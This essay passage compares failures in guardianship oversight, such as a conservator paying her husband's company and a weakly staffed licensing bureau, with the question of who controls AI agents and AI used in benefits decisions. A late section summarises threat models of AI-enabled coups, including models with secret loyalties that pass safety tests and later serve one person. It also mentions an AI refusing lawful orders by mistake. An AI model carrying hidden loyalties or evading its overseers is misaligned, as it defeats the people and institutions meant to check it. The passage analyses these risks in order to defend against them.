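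### The Friend case

Angelique Friend, a licensed professional conservator in Ventura County, California, was managing about $20 million of other people's money in 2022. She often hired her husband, David Esquibias, as her lawyer and his company, Townsgate In-Home Services, to look after her clients, and the clients paid for both. Esquibias founded Townsgate in 2019, the year he and Friend married. The news organisation CalMatters investigated the arrangement in early 2026, and Piedmont Exedra republished its article as *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband's company*. The $2.7 million came from clients in six cases between 2019 and 2025, and the judge, Roger Lund, approved the payments.

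Friend and her husband often told the court about the relationship in these cases, but CalMatters found at least two in which she did not disclose that he owned Townsgate. One client's son learned of the connection only after his mother died. Court staff whispered about the arrangement, other lawyers found it troubling, and several families complained.

One of the clients, Grace Brown, had dementia. Over about three years, Friend paid Townsgate $873,000 of her $1.1 million. In January 2024, Lund wrote in a tentative ruling that Friend had paid at least $583,000 without the court's prior approval, "severely depleting" Brown's funds. He added that he wanted to discuss making Friend repay her. His final order approved the charges and did not mention repayment. Nobody can establish what changed his mind at the hearing, because Ventura County had stopped requiring transcripts in probate cases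 in 2022.

A transcript does survive from a 2022 hearing at which another client's family objected. Lund replied that Townsgate charged at or slightly below the market rate, and that this was enough for the court. But a low hourly rate does not show that a client needs all the hours billed. Townsgate received about $25,000 a month to look after Mary Jane Vind, and when Friend later moved her to a nursing home, the monthly bill fell to $7,500. Care at home often costs more than a nursing home, and some people want it anyway. The judge still needed someone with no stake in the answer to tell him how much care Vind needed and whether she could afford it.

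Lund did become more doubtful. In May 2023 he asked Friend to prove that Vind had no reasonable alternative to Townsgate, and in March 2024 he issued a tentative ruling telling Vind to stop using Townsgate for another client, James Mabry. By then she had moved both clients into care homes, and Mabry's lawyer called the question moot.

Some of those involved defended the arrangement. A lawyer whose firm represented at least two of the clients said Townsgate did an outstanding job at a reduced rate, and that he saw no conflict as long as the court knew and approved. His family trust had lent Friend $1 million in 2018. The son who had not known about the connection was glad his mother could live out her last days at home. Friend told CalMatters that she had followed the law and that the court and the state's licensing agency, the Professional Fiduciaries Bureau, had consistently confirmed the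 standard of her work.

But neither the Bureau nor the court had done much checking. An advocate for older people complained to the Bureau about Townsgate in 2023, and the Bureau has not reported any response. When asked whether Friend had complied with its conflict-of-interest rules, the Bureau said the court was better placed to judge. The judge approved the payments. Friend could then cite her yearly licence renewals and the court's orders as evidence that two monitors had found nothing wrong.

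Disclosure did not protect these clients, because the one person who could act on it did not. It may even have helped Friend, by letting her say she had hidden nothing. A company that controls an AI could gain the same advantage by reporting a conflict of interest to a regulator that files the report and does nothing. For example, the company could disclose that its AI adviser recommends its own products.

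### What the next judge did

Lund moved to family court in the autumn of 2025, weeks after CalMatters began sending questions to court officials. A group of lawyers asked the presiding judge to reconsider the transfer, and Esquibias's signature was the first on their letter. The new probate judge, Gilbert Romero, told Friend in February 2026 that he doubted he could approve her arrangements with her husband.

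His reasons appear in notes for a hearing in March, Ventura County Superior Court's *In The Matter of Brenna Nichol Clark* (2026). California's court rules forbid a conservator to hire relatives for a fee when reasonable alternatives exist. If a relative does provide services, the rule sets four conditions:

- the conservator must fully disclose the relationship to the court;
- the terms must be in the protected person's best interest, compared with what independent providers offer;
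- the relative must do the work competently;
- the conservator must be able to supervise it properly.

Friend had met the disclosure condition but had given the court no evidence comparing her husband's terms with those of other lawyers, so Romero decided that she could not keep him as her lawyer in that case. Romero used the same reasoning in a second case, *In the Matter of Meribeth Geauque Anderson* (2026). The rule had required all four conditions all along, and Lund could have reached the same decision at any time.

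In January, Romero himself had approved Esquibias's fees in both cases without considering a statute that bars such payments to a conservator's spouse unless the court specifically finds that they benefit the protected person. He reopened those approvals nearly three weeks after the article appeared. "I have an obligation to correct myself," he said, according to CalMatters (2026). He then blocked the fees in three cases and ordered Friend to stop hiring Townsgate. In a fourth case, he suspended her as trustee of a family trust that had paid the company $1.1 million.

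He could review only the orders he had signed himself, so he could do nothing about the years of payments Lund had approved. Friend objected even to his limited rulings, arguing that it was wrong to apply a new view to arrangements the court had known about and accepted. Her objection has some force, since people need to be able to rely on a court's decisions. That reliance also means that a monitor who approves things without checking can do more harm than one who never looks, because the approval may protect the guardian later. Regulators who certify an AI system after a superficial review would create the same problem for their successors.

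In 1987 a lawyer for Pennsylvania's legislature argued against more supervision by asking who would guard the guardian guarding the guardian. The Ventura case suggests that outsiders can, if they have access to the records. Nobody above Lund stepped in during the years of approvals, but a reporter could read his orders because the files were public. She could not examine most of Friend's private trust cases, which normally have no public file, so outsiders don't know whether the same thing happened there.

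### California's reforms

California had once been the leader in monitoring. In the 1970s it created court investigators, who knocked on doors to check that protected people were alive and well treated and had food in the fridge. In 1987 it was the only state where the Associated Press found investigators making periodic visits at state expense. They had caught conservators spending clients' money on their own businesses and physically abusing clients. A judge in Fresno said he shuddered to think what the court would do without the investigators.

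By 2005 the system had deteriorated. That November the Los Angeles Times published *Guardians for Profit*, based on more than 2,400 cases, including every one handled by professionals in Southern California between 1997 and 2003. According to Karp and Wood's summary, it found that conservators ignored their clients' needs, plundered estates and charged hefty fees, while judges rarely took action against them. Tight budgets and a steep rise in the number of older people under conservatorship had weakened the investigators' work.

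The legislature responded in 2006 with laws that created the Professional Fiduciaries Bureau to license professionals and enforce a code of conduct. This was a sensible way to address judges' dependence on the people they appoint. Unlike a judge, the Bureau does not need anyone to take the next case, and it can in principle combine complaints from several counties.

The Bureau has had trouble finding out what happens in court. *"A false front"*, the second article in the CalMatters series, republished by Piedmont Exedra, describes how the Bureau relies on licensees to report their own removals, resignations and settlements. One licensee, Leyla Zabih, resigned as conservator of an 83-year-old woman in 2020 after relatives objected to Zabih's spending. In the settlement, the family agreed not to report her to the Bureau. A judge approved the settlement, although the Bureau's rules forbid licensees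 to make such agreements. On her next annual statement, Zabih answered "no" when asked whether she had resigned or settled after a complaint.

Zabih then failed to file her final accounting, and the court found her in breach of the settlement. The family asked the judge to report her to the Bureau. The judge refused Zabih any further pay, but crossed out the paragraph of the order that would have reported her. The Bureau eventually cited Zabih for late statements and for working with an expired licence. Its citations did not mention the resignation or the settlement.

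A 2021 law was supposed to close this gap by requiring courts to tell the Bureau when a judge punishes a professional for abusing a licence. It takes effect only if the legislature pays for it. Five years later the legislature had not done so, according to a spokesperson for the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts.

The Bureau has also failed to act on warnings that did reach it. It began receiving complaints about the fiduciary Donna Bogdanovich within months of licensing her. Around 2018 someone warned it that she was moving money between clients' accounts, but it closed that complaint because it had no contact details for the alleged victim. The next year one of her clients, Vinyasi, complained that she was not paying his rent, and the Bureau took no action against her at the time. He later became homeless. Her scheme was exposed in 2022, when a victim went to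 the Los Angeles police. She pleaded no contest to taking more than $1 million from her clients, some of it while she was on probation with the Bureau.

In the spring of 2026 the Bureau had nearly 900 licensees and one employee. Its other three positions, including chief, were vacant, though its parent department gave it some support. It had received 174 complaints in 2025, more than three a week, which is a heavy load for one employee even with help. Some complaints are unfounded and one person may attract several, so the total doesn't show how many licensees misbehaved. Serious disciplinary cases took the Bureau years.

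The legislature made one useful change in 2023, when it let the Bureau revoke the licence of anyone who refused to cooperate with an investigation, as Bogdanovich had for years. At the same time, at the Bureau's request, it stopped the Bureau from telling the public whether a court has found that a licensee breached a duty, or whether a licensee has family ties to a company that clients pay. Someone looking for a trustworthy conservator could not have learned about Townsgate from the Bureau.

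CalMatters reported that Governor Gavin Newsom appointed a new chief, Nicole Dragoo, in July 2026, almost two years after the post fell vacant and a few months after the series began. In August the series turned to Los Angeles. LAist's *State prosecutors say an LA fiduciary stole millions from seniors* (2026) reported that courts there had missed warning signs and that many of California's safeguards had been abandoned or ignored.

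### Florida had lawyers and hearings

Florida is a good test of whether better legal procedure would have solved the problem. In 1987 the courts in Broward County, around Fort Lauderdale, already appointed a lawyer for each person facing guardianship and a three-member committee to examine them. Dennis Koson, a forensic psychiatrist, reviewed 200 of the county's cases. In 90 percent of them, the person's own lawyer told the judge that no hearing was necessary. In 44 percent, the lawyer also served on the examining committee and so helped decide whether the client was competent.

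The lawyers received $125 for a brief interview and had little reason to do more. In one case, a medical report said an elderly woman was more coherent in the morning than in the evening. Her lawyer interviewed her at 7.20 p.m., found her incoherent and waived the hearing.

A state appeals court ruled that summer that every case must have a hearing. But a hearing is of limited use if nobody argues the person's side. The reporters watched the case of a 74-year-old woman named Billie, who got a hearing only because one psychiatrist on her three-person committee found her competent. Her lawyer had already told the court that, in his "lay opinion", she seemed to have Alzheimer's disease. She joked with the people around the table but could not remember the name of her bank. The hearing lasted a few minutes and ended with the court appointing her a guardian.

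Florida later tightened its law. By 2007, according to Karp and Wood, courts had to appoint a lawyer for everyone facing guardianship, guardians had to file a financial accounting and a plan every year, and judges could remove those who filed late. A respondent to the 2020 survey said that a state office now investigates complaints about professional guardians, while court staff handle complaints about relatives who serve as guardians. Rebecca Fierle's billing still went on for a decade before a county comptroller examined it.

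### Money, incentives or law?

Lack of money explains a good deal. A judge with no staff cannot visit anyone, and with one employee the Bureau cannot properly investigate more than three complaints a week. The 2021 notification law is the clearest example, since it has no effect until the legislature funds it. The decline of California's investigators also shows that a good system needs money every year, even when newspapers aren't covering it.

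But a lack of money does not explain failures that could have been avoided without more of it. Lund had the accountings, had noticed the conflict of interest and had a rule that let him refuse the payments. The judge in Zabih's case had to make an effort to strike out the paragraph that would have reported her. In Broward County, many lawyers who were already being paid to represent people waived their clients' right to a hearing. A larger budget would have helped only if it had also changed these people's incentives.

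Bad law was a serious problem in 1987, when 25 states still accepted "advanced age" as grounds for guardianship. It's a weaker explanation now. California's rule on hiring relatives was adequate once a judge enforced it, and Florida had most of the procedures reformers wanted. Legislators are still responsible for some failures, such as the 2023 secrecy rules and the years when a licensee could escape discipline by ignoring the Bureau's letters.

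The incentives explanation fits the Ventura case best. The court's rule on relatives was the same under both judges, and there is no sign that its budget had grown. But the judge had changed, and a reporter was asking questions. The effects of these two changes are hard to separate, since Romero had doubts before the article appeared. But in March he reopened fees he had approved in January, so publicity probably mattered. Before the publicity, Lund risked very little by approving the payments, while refusing them would have risked a dispute with well-connected professionals.

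Romero's handling of the family trust offers a way to change those incentives without hiring many more staff. In Ventura County Superior Court's *In re the Mettler Revocable Living Trust Dated June 14 2004* (2026), he treated the payments to Townsgate as a presumed breach of fiduciary duty, so Friend, not the family, had to prove whether the deal was fair and her client had been fully advised. A regulator could put the same burden on a company whose AI steers people towards the company's own products. The company has the records and the experts, and it would have to stop the practice if it could not justify it.

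## Who controls what an AI decides for others, and how far does the comparison hold?

Ruth's guardian is easy to identify because a judge signed an order that names Karen and sets out her powers. People affected by an AI rarely have a document that shows who controls it. The company that built the system, the organisation that uses it and the government may share control, and each may have its own reasons to misuse it.

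### Companies whose agents use people's accounts

OpenAI launched AI agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to its cheaper ChatGPT Plus subscription on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and look for ways to help before the user asks. A Dot might find that a television its user recently bought now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that a Dot can keep working after the user closes the app. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that it can also sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords, though purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval.

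Meta released a rival agent for adults, Muse, on 8 September. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Meta wrote in a blog post that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent within six weeks. They used it mostly for shopping, and their average purchase was over $200, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*.

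These users choose their agent, give it instructions and can disconnect it, so the arrangement is closer to a power of attorney than to a guardianship. That is only partly reassuring, because most of the abusive decision-makers in the 2020 study of six states held a power of attorney.

Besides the user, OpenAI and Meta also instruct their agents, deciding how they search, what they recommend and when they ask permission. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. It would then earn money from sellers while acting for buyers, much as Angelique Friend's household earned money from a care company while she acted for its clients. Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026), but a fee on sales is not advertising. *Your agent, whose interests?* (Azhar, 2026) warns that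 an agent like this, if it works, ends up between its user and everything the user buys.

The fee is only a plan, and none of these reports describes Muse steering anyone to a worse deal. If every seller paid the same fee, Meta would have little reason to favour one over another. But Meta would earn more when Muse recommended buying something than when it recommended waiting.

### Organisations that decide claims and benefits

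An American of Ruth's age usually has health insurance through Medicare. In 2025 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs it, announced a six-year trial called WISeR, to begin in January 2026 in Washington and five other states. Technology companies would use AI to help judge whether certain treatments, such as keyhole surgery for an arthritic knee, met Medicare's rules. Only a licensed clinician could refuse coverage. But the companies would receive a share of the money Medicare saved by not paying for unsuitable care, which gives them a reason to judge more care unsuitable.

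At least two parties share control here. Medicare writes the coverage rules and the payment formula, while the company chooses and runs the AI. Ruth's doctor can argue with a refusal, but Ruth did not choose the company and cannot dismiss it. Her position is therefore closer than a Muse user's to that of a person under guardianship, even if she is capable of deciding whether she wants the operation.

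Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, points out that having users pay for AI protects the people it affects only when they are also the users. Some people hope payment would remove companies' need to make money by being disloyal to users. But if a hospital bought a system to help its doctors make decisions about patients, the patients would have no say as customers.

### Governments, and the fight over Claude

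A government can use AI on people who are neither its customers nor its clients, and it has police and soldiers to enforce the resulting decisions. But it usually buys the AI from a company, which may want to limit what the government does with it.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began when the company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the effect as a blacklisting from military contracts.

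On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's label of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel label under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

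On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says the secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

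Anthropic and the Pentagon each had some control over Claude, and each saw the other's control as the danger. Anthropic wanted to limit how the military used the model, while the Pentagon did not want a contractor to be able to change a system it relied on. A monitor would have to examine both to see how the military used Claude and what changes Anthropic made.

The people the military might watch or target were not parties to the case. If two guardians quarrelled over Ruth's care, the judge would have to ask what was best for Ruth. The appeals court instead had to decide whether the Pentagon had enough support for its label. A developer's refusal may protect the public, but only while the developer's views happen to match the public's interests, and only until the government finds a more willing supplier.

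### Should developers owe a fiduciary duty?

Karen must be loyal to Ruth because the law attaches that duty to her role. Erickson (2026) observes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational AI has no such duty, so it could favour an advertiser over a user without the user knowing. Several scholars would like to change this. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) gives the example of a user asking ChatGPT to book a hotel. If the law that governs human agents applied, ChatGPT would be forbidden to choose a worse room in order to earn OpenAI a higher commission.

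Boine lists four conditions that the legal scholar Tamar Frankel found in fiduciary relationships generally. The fiduciary offers a socially useful service, usually one that requires expertise. The fiduciary needs power or property belonging to someone else to perform it. Handing this over puts that person at risk, and monitoring the fiduciary closely would be too burdensome for them. Muse fits these conditions fairly well, because its users give it access to their accounts, and checking every step it takes would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

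Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, makes a fuller argument about AI assistants that people use over long periods. Developers have continuing discretion over things that matter to users, including their time, mental health and ability to make decisions. Users can't see how a developer trains or monitors its system, so they can't protect themselves properly. They also come to rely on the system as they tell it more about their lives.

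Lange concedes that discretion alone doesn't create a fiduciary duty. An employer has wide discretion over an employee's livelihood without becoming the employee's fiduciary. The duty also requires an undertaking, meaning a promise to serve someone else's interests. The promise may be spoken or merely implied, but the person it is made to must have good reason to count on it. A developer can make this promise through design. An assistant that offers advice, remembers a user's worries and seems concerned about them invites the user to believe it is on their side. Lange argues that a disclaimer in the terms of service does not necessarily cancel that promise.

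The promise is stronger if the developer built the system for sensitive advice or companionship, if it invites users to disclose a lot, and if it is meant for long use. A tool that someone uses once to convert a file probably wouldn't qualify. A general assistant that someone has used for months and told about their life would. Once a developer crosses the threshold, Lange argues, it owes four duties:

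- loyalty, which forbids it to put its own interests ahead of the user's;
- care, which includes finding out whether its system is gradually harming people;
- good faith, which limits it to purposes the user has signed up for;
- candour, which requires it to tell users about important facts and changes.

Good faith has a close parallel in Washington's guardianship law, which forbids Karen to replace Ruth's values with her own. Lange imagines a developer that changes its assistant to resist users' requests more often, because it thinks this is better for them. It announces the change in advance and expects to lose business by it. The developer isn't selfish or secretive, but Lange still finds a breach, because users never authorised it to impose its view of how they should live. (Changes needed to obey the law or prevent abuse are different, provided that safety is the developer's real reason.)

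### What loyalty would require

Unlike a breach of the duty of care, a breach of the duty of loyalty does not depend on harm. A trustee who invests trust money in a business she profits from has breached her duty of loyalty even if the investment does well, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgment free of that conflict. Boine quotes an example from the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards about Target, the American retailer. Target had worked out which customers were pregnant and found that they disliked receiving coupons that revealed this, so it began hiding the coupons among offers for products such as wine glasses and lawn mower blades. It might be hard to show that this injured anyone, but a company loyal to those customers would not have done it.

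Lange would require a developer to eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. Otherwise, the developer must neutralise the conflict by keeping it from affecting decisions about users, or, if that also fails, stop the conflicted activity. For Muse, eliminating the conflict would mean dropping the sales fee. Neutralising it might mean separating the staff responsible for revenue from those who train the agent, recording the reasons for design decisions and letting independent reviewers examine them.

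Lange is more worried about companies that train assistants to keep people engaged. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can remove the commission and keep the advice. If a developer trains a model on how long people keep chatting, the conflict of interest becomes part of how the model gives advice, and the two are hard to separate with current methods.

Fiduciary law also has a remedy that would suit Meta's fee. Under what Boine calls the no-profit rule, a fiduciary must give up any profit from a conflicted transaction. A court applying the rule could remove the incentive by taking away the fee, without needing proof that a user had paid too much for a television.

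Erickson's milder proposal would let a company disclose a conflict, eliminate it or decline to advise. If lenders who offer expensive short-term loans had funded the company, its AI would have to reveal this before advising a small business on borrowing. Disclosure did little for Friend's clients, who could not fire her, but it could do more for a Muse user, who can shop elsewhere. However, Lange points out that people forget general warnings given at sign-up or assume the warnings don't apply to their current conversation. For a conflict that affects thousands of small purchases, the stricter rule seems better.

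Erickson also argues that the duty of loyalty could fall on the companies that design and deploy an AI, which answers the objection that an AI is only a tool and can't be expected to be loyal. This is the more sensible arrangement, since only the company has money to repay. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) would also build the duties into the system itself when an AI interprets brain signals, because users can't observe how it reads them.

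Lange acknowledges that the theory covers people who choose to use an assistant, and leaves open what happens in workplaces, institutions and other settings where they have no choice. This is a large gap, because it leaves out the people most like Ruth. For example, a company that reviews Medicare requests makes its promises to Medicare and never agrees to act for the patient.

Guardianship law avoids this problem because Karen's duty comes with her appointment, whether or not Ruth trusts her. A legislature could similarly attach duties to the job of deciding claims with AI. Claimants need an impartial reviewer who takes care, gives honest reasons and earns nothing from a refusal, which rules out payment based on savings. Loyalty to each claimant would be the wrong duty because a reviewer who was loyal to everyone would have to approve every claim.

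### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

The best-known criticism of this kind of theory predates current AI agents. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar, had proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company like Facebook could not be loyal to its users because its directors already owed a duty to the company and its shareholders. Facebook made its money by holding people's attention and selling advertising based on their data. Real loyalty to users would mean giving up much of that business, and Khan and Pozen doubted that a vague duty would make the company do that. They also feared that calling Facebook a fiduciary would make it look trustworthy and weaken the case for stronger measures, such as breaking it up.

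Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors may pursue profit only within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would not betray their shareholders by obeying it, any more than they do by obeying other regulations. He also thought a government could both impose fiduciary duties and enforce competition law.

Balkin has the stronger legal argument, but the commercial pressure remains. Law firms and medical offices do operate under fiduciary duties, as Erickson points out, but most American states bar outside investors from owning law firms, largely to protect lawyers' independence from investors seeking a return. No such rule protects AI developers. Investor pressure also varies, and some companies limit it. Anthropic, for example, has a voting structure that would give public shareholders almost no control.

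In the Ventura County cases, Friend already owed her clients a fiduciary duty, but it did not stop her from hiring her husband's company. It did give Judge Romero a legal basis for refusing the payments and making her justify them. A duty of loyalty did little to protect Grace Brown, and the cases suggest it would do as little for Muse users without a monitor willing to enforce it.

### Capable adults can lose control too

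The most obvious difference between guardianship and AI is that Ruth needed help with decisions, while most people affected by AI don't. This makes personal agents easier to check. A capable user can read a receipt, compare prices, complain without anyone treating the complaint as a symptom, and switch to another company. Some of Muse's 10 million users surely have dementia, but they are a minority.

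Being capable helps a person much less when the law has already given the decision to someone else. In *The Political Economy of Conservatorship*, Harris (2024) argues that American officials and private citizens used guardianship to take property from people who were deemed incapable largely because of their race. In parts of the South before the Civil War, free Black people could not make contracts or go to court without a white guardian.

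The clearest example is land in Oklahoma. In 1887 Congress began dividing land that tribes had held in common into plots for individual members. It at first restricted members' right to sell, on the theory that Native Americans were not yet competent to manage property. By 1908 it had given Oklahoma's county courts authority over the land of five tribes. About 64,000 Native Americans had a share in that land, and by one estimate that Harris cites, nine in ten of them then sold, mostly to white buyers. In 1924 three investigators for Native rights and women's organisations, including the Sioux writer Gertrude Bonnin, reported that the prices had been too low.

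The county courts also appointed guardians, and land with oil under it attracted people who wanted the role. Bonnin and her colleagues described how would-be guardians asked the court to declare a landowner incompetent promptly after oil was discovered on the plot. Guardians gave the owners small weekly allowances out of the owners' own money and could make them spend the allowances at approved shops. They lent the owners' money to friends. Some bought cars at the market price and sold them to Osage people in their care for five times as much.

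Marcelene and Stella Farve, two Choctaw sisters, inherited land containing asphalt and reputedly worth about $40,000. Marcelene was ready to sell her share for $450 because the buyer had told her that was all it was worth. When someone petitioned for a guardian, a lawyer asked Stella, who had never been to school, how many five-dollar bills make a hundred. She refused to say, and when the judge ordered her to answer, she admitted she probably couldn't. The trial judge declined to appoint a guardian. In 1912 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overruled him and held the sisters mentally incompetent to protect their property.

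The danger was real, since a buyer was trying to cheat the sisters. But the court could have worried about the sale without declaring them incompetent. Harris objects that it used the attempted fraud as evidence that the sisters should lose control of their land. They didn't know the price of asphalt, which is a reason to get a valuation. Many people who can manage their own affairs don't know it either.

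Fiduciary duty did little to protect these landowners, because the people who were supposed to enforce it had reasons not to. County judges stood for election every two years and depended on white guardians' votes. Lawyers collected fees from the estates, and shopkeepers wanted the guardians' business. In 1913 Oklahoma limited each guardian to five wards from outside the guardian's own family. The limit reduced how many estates one person could plunder but didn't change anyone's incentives.

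Such cases continued after allotment. In 2004 a Tennessee judge placed Michael Oher, a Black teenager who later played professional football, under the full control of a wealthy white couple who had taken him in, although he had no known physical or psychological disabilities, according to the order. Oher says the couple told him that a conservatorship was practically the same as adoption. The conservatorship had lasted almost twenty years when he asked a court to end it.

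A person's competence protects them only if someone with authority has to listen. A capable adult can write an excellent appeal against an automated refusal and still lose if nobody reads it. The Farve case also shows the danger of letting the powerful define what counts as normal. An AI that scored people as fraud risks because they were paid in cash or moved house often would repeat the court's mistake of treating an unfamiliar way of life as a defect.

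### Nobody appointed the controller

Karen's appointment gives her monitor somewhere to start, because anyone can compare her conduct with the judge's order and the inventory of Ruth's property.

In most cases, a company can start using AI to assess people without anything like the court order that appoints a guardian. Nobody has to show beforehand that the AI is necessary or list the decisions it may make, and no court opens a file. This makes checks harder, because a monitor must first discover that the system exists and who runs it. A user's click on "I agree" is a kind of appointment, but the company writes the terms and can usually change them.

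Regulators do not appoint AI developers, which does have one advantage. Judge Lund had approved Friend's payments for years, so criticising her meant admitting his own mistakes. A regulator that never chose a developer does not have that reason to hold back criticism, though it would if it started certifying AI systems.

A lack of appointment is also easier to remedy than a lack of capacity. A legislature can require a licence, a public register or a written statement of what an AI may decide, and a government that buys AI can put limits in the contract. The Pentagon dispute shows how fragile such limits can be when the buyer is the state.

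### One controller, millions of people

Paul Kormanik, the Ohio guardian who pleaded guilty to theft, had more than 400 people in his care, which was plainly too many. Muse acquired about 25,000 times as many users in six weeks. By the best available estimate, more than seven people have a Muse agent for every adult under guardianship in the United States.

At that size, a controller can do great harm without seriously hurting any one person. Suppose Muse made one $200 purchase for each of 10 million users and caused each to overpay by 1 percent. Hardly anyone would notice losing $2, and nobody would sue over it. Together the users would lose $20 million, almost four times what guardians took in GAO's 20 cases. Such a loss shows up only when someone combines many people's records. Lange notes that usually only the developer has those records, and concludes that the developer has a duty to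 look for such losses.

However, size makes some checks easier. To check 400 guardians, a court has to examine 400 people, but a monitor checking Muse can concentrate on one company and a few versions of one system. Correcting a fault in Muse could protect every user at once, whereas removing one dishonest guardian does not protect the clients of the next dishonest one.

A monitor may also hesitate to act against a controller that millions of people depend on. Courts that were short of guardians tolerated late reports, and a government that relied on two or three AI developers could be similarly lenient with them.

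### An AI can keep a record

Most of what Karen does for Ruth goes unrecorded, including what Karen says when Ruth asks to go home, and no judge can rerun her decision to choose the nursing home. An AI agent can store its instructions, the pages it visited, the options it considered and the purchase it made. An auditor with access could also give it the same shopping task a thousand times, varying only which sellers paid a fee, to see whether its recommendations changed.

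The strongest reason to think that AI could be easier to check than guardians is that its actions can be logged automatically as they happen. If the controller cannot alter that log, it is better evidence than a guardian's accounting, which is a summary prepared by the person under suspicion.

But the controller normally holds the log and decides what goes into it. A record of Muse's purchases also wouldn't show why Meta designed it to recommend certain shops. To find that out, a monitor would need the instructions Meta gave the system, the goals Meta used in training and the internal discussion of both. Lange wants developers to record the basis for such decisions in a form that outsiders can review.

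Logs can expose the people they are supposed to protect, because a complete record of what someone's agent has done is close to a record of that person's life. Lange acknowledges that a developer's duty to detect harm requires it to watch users more closely, which gives the developer more power over them. A monitor could reduce this danger by checking samples or using test accounts, but it would miss some harms.

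Somebody also has to read the AI's logs. Judges in San Diego had Robert Kronemyer's accountings and signed them while he stole from his client. An unread log would do no more to prevent abuse than those accountings did, although it might help a prosecutor afterwards.

### When the state controls the AI

If Karen steals from Ruth, the judge who hears the case does not work for Karen. A private company that controls an AI also answers to courts and regulators it does not control, even if it lobbies them. But a government using AI on its own citizens may control the body that is supposed to check it. In the United States, for example, the president appoints and can dismiss both the defence secretary and the inspector general who investigates the secretary's department.

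This makes checks harder, and the Oklahoma land cases show how badly it can hurt people with little political power. The county judges were formally independent of the guardians, but they needed the guardians' votes to keep their jobs. The landowners had a court, a procedure and a right to an honest guardian, but people who gained from their losses controlled all three. Harris argues that access to a court can hide this harm by making the system look fair.

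State control isn't always so complete. Courts, legislatures and the press can be independent of the officials they examine, and two federal courts reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's labels for Anthropic. Unlike private companies, public agencies must also obey constitutional limits and, in many cases, give reasons for their decisions. But secrecy weakens these protections in military and intelligence work, where an AI could do some of the greatest harm. Whoever monitors a state controller needs a budget, staff and access to records that the controller cannot take away.

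### Could a controller escape every check?

Some researchers fear that control of advanced AI could let a few people take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that anyone seizing power has always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can refuse to carry out orders. AI systems capable of replacing these people could remove that obstacle. (This is a different danger from people willingly handing decisions to AI, which leaders of AI companies argued about in November 2026.)

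Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone at an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that systems pass their safety tests, enter military service and later act for that person. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design until nobody could resist. They recommend rules against such uses, audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers.

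The argument supports concerns on both sides of the Pentagon dispute. A military has reason not to trust a developer that can alter its models, since they could have a secret loyalty. The developer has reason to insist on limits because AI could give one leader an army that obeys without question. Excluding a supplier for insisting on limits would increase the danger of such an army, unless the remaining suppliers insist on them too.

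One reply is that people will remain necessary for a long time. Armies and ministries adopt technology slowly, and someone has to maintain the machines, supply them with power and guard the buildings. This is a reasonable objection to predictions of an imminent coup, but it weakens as governments give AI more of the work. A plot would also need to replace only enough people to stop the rest from resisting.

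Competition may also prevent any group from getting too far ahead. If several companies and governments have AI of similar strength, they can expose or resist one another. But this protects people only while the rivals remain evenly matched and independent, and it does little against a government that can order companies within its borders to cooperate.

The proposed remedies also carry risks. Giving more people access to the strongest AI makes it harder for one group to dominate, but easier for a criminal to obtain a dangerous tool. An AI that refuses unlawful orders could stop a coup, as a soldier who refuses them might. It could also refuse a lawful order by mistake, and a government may reasonably ask who wrote the AI's rules.

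No one has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how institutions will respond. Guardianship cases show how much ordinary remedies depend on the monitor being stronger than the person it monitors, though we can't use them to estimate how likely such a coup is. Police could arrest April Parks and a judge could send her to prison, although years too late for the Norths. A controller that had taken over the police and the courts could ignore their orders, so the checks on it would have to work before it gained that power.

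## What should a controller have to report?

Judges depend heavily on what guardians tell them, so a useful report commits Karen to facts that someone else can check.

### The parts of a guardian's report

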